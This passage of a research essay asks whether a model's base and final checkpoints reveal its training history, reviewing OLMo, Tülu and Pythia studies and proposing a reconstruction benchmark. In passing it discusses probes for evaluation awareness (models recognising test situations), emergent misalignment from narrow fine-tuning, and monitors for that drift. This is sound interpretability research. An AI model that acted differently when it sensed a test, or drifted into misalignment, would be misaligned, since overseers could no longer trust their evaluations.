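Penalising the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammar, so the researchers call the structure necessary for complex grammar. That claim is a little strong, because 0.67 is still well above guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually found other ways to represent some of what it had lost. The penalty may also have damaged more than this structure, since a model that can't attend to related words loses information it could have used in other ways.

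The structure also competed with something useful. Models trained without it for 3,000 steps ended up slightly better, though this advantage faded in longer runs. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty around step 6,000, just as an alternative strategy was forming. When they suppressed the structure for longer, it never appeared in its usual form.

Chen and colleagues also compared ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, and found no correlation between the strength of the structure and the models' abilities. Someone with only these finished models could reasonably have concluded that the structure was unimportant, but the intervention suggests the opposite.

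Earlier training can affect the result of chat-tuning in a similar way. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two models whose pretraining ended with different data, web text for one and safety text for the other. Both then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They learned the task equally well, with overlapping learning curves and accuracies of 59.4% and 58.7%. But the refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points in the model that had finished on web text and by 6.1 in the other. The reward did not involve refusal. Comparing either model only before and after reinforcement learning would make the arithmetic training look like the whole cause of the drop, but its size depended on the pretraining data.

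### Chat-tuning, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the supervised training of the conversational OLMo 3 7B model starts from a checkpoint of the reasoning model, not from the base. That checkpoint had learned to write out reasoning before answering, and the developers then trained it on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed. The habit of writing out reasoning presumably appeared and was then trained away, which a comparison of the base with the final conversational model would not show.

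Several other measures changed almost entirely in the supervised stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well the four released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B recall information from the prompt, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read that information from the activations.

| Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
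| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall failures in 400 tests | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.787 | 0.953 | about the same | about the same |

Tuning removed 146 failures, 136 of them (93%) in the supervised stage. The number of failures fell at every stage, so its directness is 1. The endpoints give the correct total here and miss only that nearly all of the drop came early. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't show which stage formed the underlying representation, because the base model may already have had it in a form that the probe read less well.

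Refusal followed a similar course in OLMo. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the base model refused little, but every later checkpoint refused nearly all the selected harmful prompts. The refusal direction in the supervised model already pointed almost the same way as in the final model, but intervening on it changed refusals much less in the supervised model than after DPO.

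*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest case for relying on endpoints. The researchers trained probes to find the direction that signals a test situation in OLMo's reasoning models. The direction was nearly the same after the supervised stage, after DPO and at the end of training, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a similarity to the later ones of 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. The researchers conclude that tuning stabilises a direction the base model already has. That is a generous reading, since a similarity of 0.72 is an angle of about 44 degrees. But the direction changed between the base model and the end of the supervised stage and barely changed after that, so comparing only the base and final models measures the size of the change correctly.

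Other changes came later in training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias towards harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped during DPO. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged in one prompt format and raised it further in the other. OLMo's reasoning model went through the same three kinds of training but never acquired the bias. Its DPO data ranked reasoning traces, while the conversational model's ranked an assistant's replies. Knowing that a change happened during DPO therefore isn't enough to explain it, and the researchers could suggest the data as the cause only because the developers had published both pipelines.

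*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a model notices when the direction for a concept is added to its activations. The score was the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. OLMo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 points after supervised fine-tuning, so it reported a concept more often when none had been added. After DPO it scored +9.8. The researchers then ran DPO themselves on the supervised checkpoint, using 5,000 of OLMo's published examples, and again got scores above chance.

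Rerunning the stage gives better evidence than comparing checkpoints saved before and after it, but outsiders can't do this for most endpoint pairs. The same researchers applied DPO to the base version of Gemma 3 27B and got at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model. They suspect Google's recipe includes stages or data they cannot replicate.

The Tülu 3 checkpoints show a less orderly pattern. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks unintended habits that models pick up from their supervised examples. During DPO and reinforcement learning, some of these habits grew and others shrank, but they generally didn't disappear. The paper found no simple rule that predicted which would grow and which would shrink. If knowing the whole recipe isn't enough to predict these changes from the supervised stage, inferring them from the final model is probably at least as hard.

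Checkpoints from within a training stage can show a trade-off that the stage's final model hides. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) includes a version of Tülu that became more reliable but less varied over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, the final model solved more problems than the model from before reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts, it solved fewer than both that model and a checkpoint from partway through the stage.

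Comparing training stages can also help show whether chat-tuning creates new concepts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a crosscoder jointly on a Qwen base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features strongly specific to the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed the weight of features the models shared. If this also holds when one stage follows the other, comparing only the base and chat models combines the effects of a stage that adds features and a stage that reuses them. A crosscoder can wrongly attribute an existing concept to a single model, though, so the reliability of these counts depends on checks such as latent scaling.

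*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews a wider set of such studies, and most of the findings it lists suggest that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. In one study, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made a model better at using information in its prompt, largely through mechanisms the starting model already had. In another, DPO left an unwanted ability in place and bypassed it.

### Looking for abrupt change in narrow fine-tuning

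Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, on harmful medical advice for example, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. If it begins abruptly, a developer could use saved checkpoints to find and study the transition, whereas the endpoints would show only the resulting bad behavior. Earlier research had reported such a transition inside the model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked again for an internal transition that reliably predicted when misalignment would begin. It produced misaligned models but found no such transition.

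They also found that a handful of good examples seemed at first to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A curve can therefore drop sharply in the expected place and still measure something other than what it is labeled as measuring. Comparing only the first and last states of a model that has been through such a cycle could suggest that little had happened.

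Other researchers are building tools to log this kind of drift. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, averages the activations and passes the average through an SAE trained on the base model. It measures drift as the change in each latent since the start of fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a similar design with an existing SAE and a Gemma 3 1B chat model tuned further on four tasks.

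If the SAE stays fixed, any change in its output must come from the model, but the SAE describes every checkpoint in terms of old concepts. The monitoring study's SAE also has only 256 latents to represent activations of about 4,000 dimensions, and averaging over neutral prompts hides changes that appear only on rare ones. How much checkpoints reveal about a model's history therefore depends on the tool researchers use to examine them.

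### When a hidden history is predictable

Comparing only endpoints loses less information if the same kind of training tends to follow the same course. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pretraining runs of Pythia models, with several model sizes and different random seeds. The runs generally followed consistent trajectories, though two runs of the 410M model were outliers. Linguistic information began to appear in the activations between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and most improvement came before step 100,000.

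This regularity may not extend to chat-tuning, because the Pythia runs share a recipe, while chat-tuning recipes differ between developers and sometimes between two branches of one model. If it did extend, researchers could use one public run to infer the history of many private ones. Someone studying a Llama pair could assume that refusal formed in the supervised stage, as it did in OLMo, and would often be right. But the harmless-option bias appeared in one OLMo branch and not in the other, so the average history of other models would have been a poor predictor in that case.

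A finished model can also keep a trace of the order of its training. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages on different data. Using only the final model, they averaged its activations on test prompts about the material from each stage. The six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training in each of the four runs they plotted. The direction from the sixth average to the fifth was enough to put the earlier stages in order too, so a researcher would have needed to know only which material came last and second to last.

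This is the best evidence that endpoints can reveal training order. It is consistent with the point that identical weights have identical properties, because models that learn the material in different orders end up with different weights. But the trace only shows the order in which the model was trained on its data. A mechanism may form long after training on the relevant examples begins, or draw on several stages at once, and the experiment doesn't test whether the time when a mechanism forms leaves a similar trace. The experiment also used separate training stages, whereas developers usually mix many kinds of examples in supervised fine-tuning.

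### The direct test

No published study appears to have inferred a training history from the two endpoints and then checked it against the hidden checkpoints. Two lines of work come close. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes how to build synthetic checkpoints on the straight line between a base model and its fine-tuned version, to infer what data the developer used. Huang and colleagues compared such checkpoints with real ones, but scored them on how well they recovered the mixture of training data. Their estimates stayed accurate whether fine-tuning lasted 9, 12 or 18 epochs (passes through the data). This is useful for estimating a mixture, but it does not show that the method can tell early changes from late ones.

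A pilot could use existing checkpoints. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used seven from the first stage of Olmo 3 32B's pretraining, from step 0 to step 656,000. Participants would receive the first and last and try to reconstruct the five in between. Because they could download those five, a proper test needs new training runs.

The organisers could run chat-tuning 24 times from one public base model, saving 40 checkpoints from each run. The runs could come in pairs that use the same data in opposite orders, for example with safety examples before general instructions in one run and after them in the other. A random guess about the order would then be right half the time. The organisers would publish the base model and the 24 final models and keep everything else private.

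They would also have to choose which mechanisms to ask about. If they picked them from the final models, no temporary mechanism could ever be on the list. They should therefore train a crosscoder on all the checkpoints, as Ge and colleagues did for Pythia, and draw some latents from the final model and some from the middle of training. Participants would get a short description of each latent and answer three questions with probabilities:

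1. In which stage did the latent first reach half of its greatest strength?
2. For a given pair of latents, which one reached that point first?
3. Was the latent's directness below 0.5, so that most of its movement was hidden from the endpoints?

The organisers can score the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a participant gave and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. If the true answer to the second question is "the first latent" for seven pairs out of ten, a participant who says 70% every time scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who can tell the pairs apart might score 0.14, a third lower.

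On the OLMo evidence, a participant could do quite well on the first question by always answering "supervised fine-tuning", without looking at the models. The organisers should therefore judge each method less by its raw score than by how it compares with that fixed answer, with the straight line between the base and final weights, and with the average history of other runs that used a known recipe. Beating all three would show that the method had recovered something about the history from this particular pair of models.

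The result would be trustworthy only if the analysis handled two problems. First, latents within one run change together, so the number of independent tests is closer to 24 than to the number of latents. Mirrored runs should also count as one unit if they share a random seed and data. Second, some pairs of latents will form too close together in time to order reliably. The organisers could measure every latent on two separate samples of text and drop any pair whose order differs between them.

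Another group of participants could receive one checkpoint from the middle of each run as well as the endpoints. If their scores improved sharply, releasing one extra checkpoint per run would recover much of the missing history. If the scores barely moved, the changes would have to be predictable from the endpoints or too brief for one snapshot to catch, and the score on the third question would help distinguish these cases. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so all 960 checkpoints would need about 13 terabytes, which is manageable.
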